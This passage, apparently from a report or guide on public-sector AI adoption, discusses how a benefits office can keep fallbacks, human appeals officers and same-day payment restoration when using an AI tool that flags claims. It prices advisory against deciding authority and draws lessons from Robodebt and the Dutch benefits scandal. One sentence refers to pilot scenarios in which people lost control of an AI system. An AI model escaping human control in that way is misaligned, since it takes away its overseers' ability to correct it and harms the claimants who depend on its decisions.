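|---|---|---|---|
| Choose claims to check | 8 | 4 | Caseworkers in practice |
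| Write to claimants | 8 | 4 | Standard letters |
| Handle a surge | 4 | 2 | Temporary staff, or paying first and checking later |
| Restore a wrongly stopped payment within a day | 8 | 0 | An official with the authority to do it |
| Work without the tool | 4 | 0 | The rehearsed fallback |

The tool can help only in the futures where it works, so the office needs another way, perhaps a slower one, to do everything on the list. The table also suggests spending money first on restoring payments within a day. That is necessary in all eight futures, and AI can't take it over because a person has to answer for the decision.

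Many capabilities need several parts to work at once. In the pilot, some scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so a single gap could ruin the response. Restoring a payment might require an appeals officer on duty, a record of why the payment stopped and a same-day bank transfer. If each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, the office can restore the payment only 73% of the time (0.9³). Unlike layers of checks, where one success is enough to catch an error, this process needs every part to work, so a backup for the least reliable part helps most.

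### Whether the measures cost more than the tool saves

Managers may object that these measures will use up the tool's savings. The objection is fair, because appeals officers, training days and spare staff are permanent costs, and the present method also harms some claimants. Jackson argues that institutions should judge AI by its net benefit, which is what remains after subtracting losses from accidents and disruption. He suggests that those who adopt AI later but manage the risks better could end up ahead. His scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate this possibility but don't show how likely it is.

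The office can do the calculation with its own numbers. With the probabilities used for the staged plan, using the flags as advice is worth £3.55 million a year. If better letters, appeals staff, training and rehearsals cost £800,000 and never prevented a failure, the tool would still be worth £2.75 million. If they cost more than £3.55 million and prevented nothing, the office would do better to refuse the tool.

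Whether the measures pay for themselves depends on how much authority the tool has. An unnoticed failure leaves the office £10 million worse off than a working tool if the flags are advice, and £40 million worse off if the tool decides. To recover £800,000 by preventing failures, the measures would have to reduce the chance of one from 20% to 12% if the flags are advice, but only to 18% if the tool decides. An office that uses flags only as advice may therefore be right to choose measures that cost very little, such as a phone number on the letter and a monthly list of successful appeals.

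Robodebt shows how misleading expected savings can be. The government wanted to recover money, but the scheme cost it about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). That is about A$710 for each false debt. The department could have spent nearly that much on a human check of every case and been no worse off, even if it recovered nothing. According to Carney, a further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million.

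The Dutch inquiry also found that officials justified fraud checks with business cases that counted recovered benefits as proceeds, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The benefits office should count recovered money as a saving only after the time for appeals has passed, and subtract whatever it later has to pay back.
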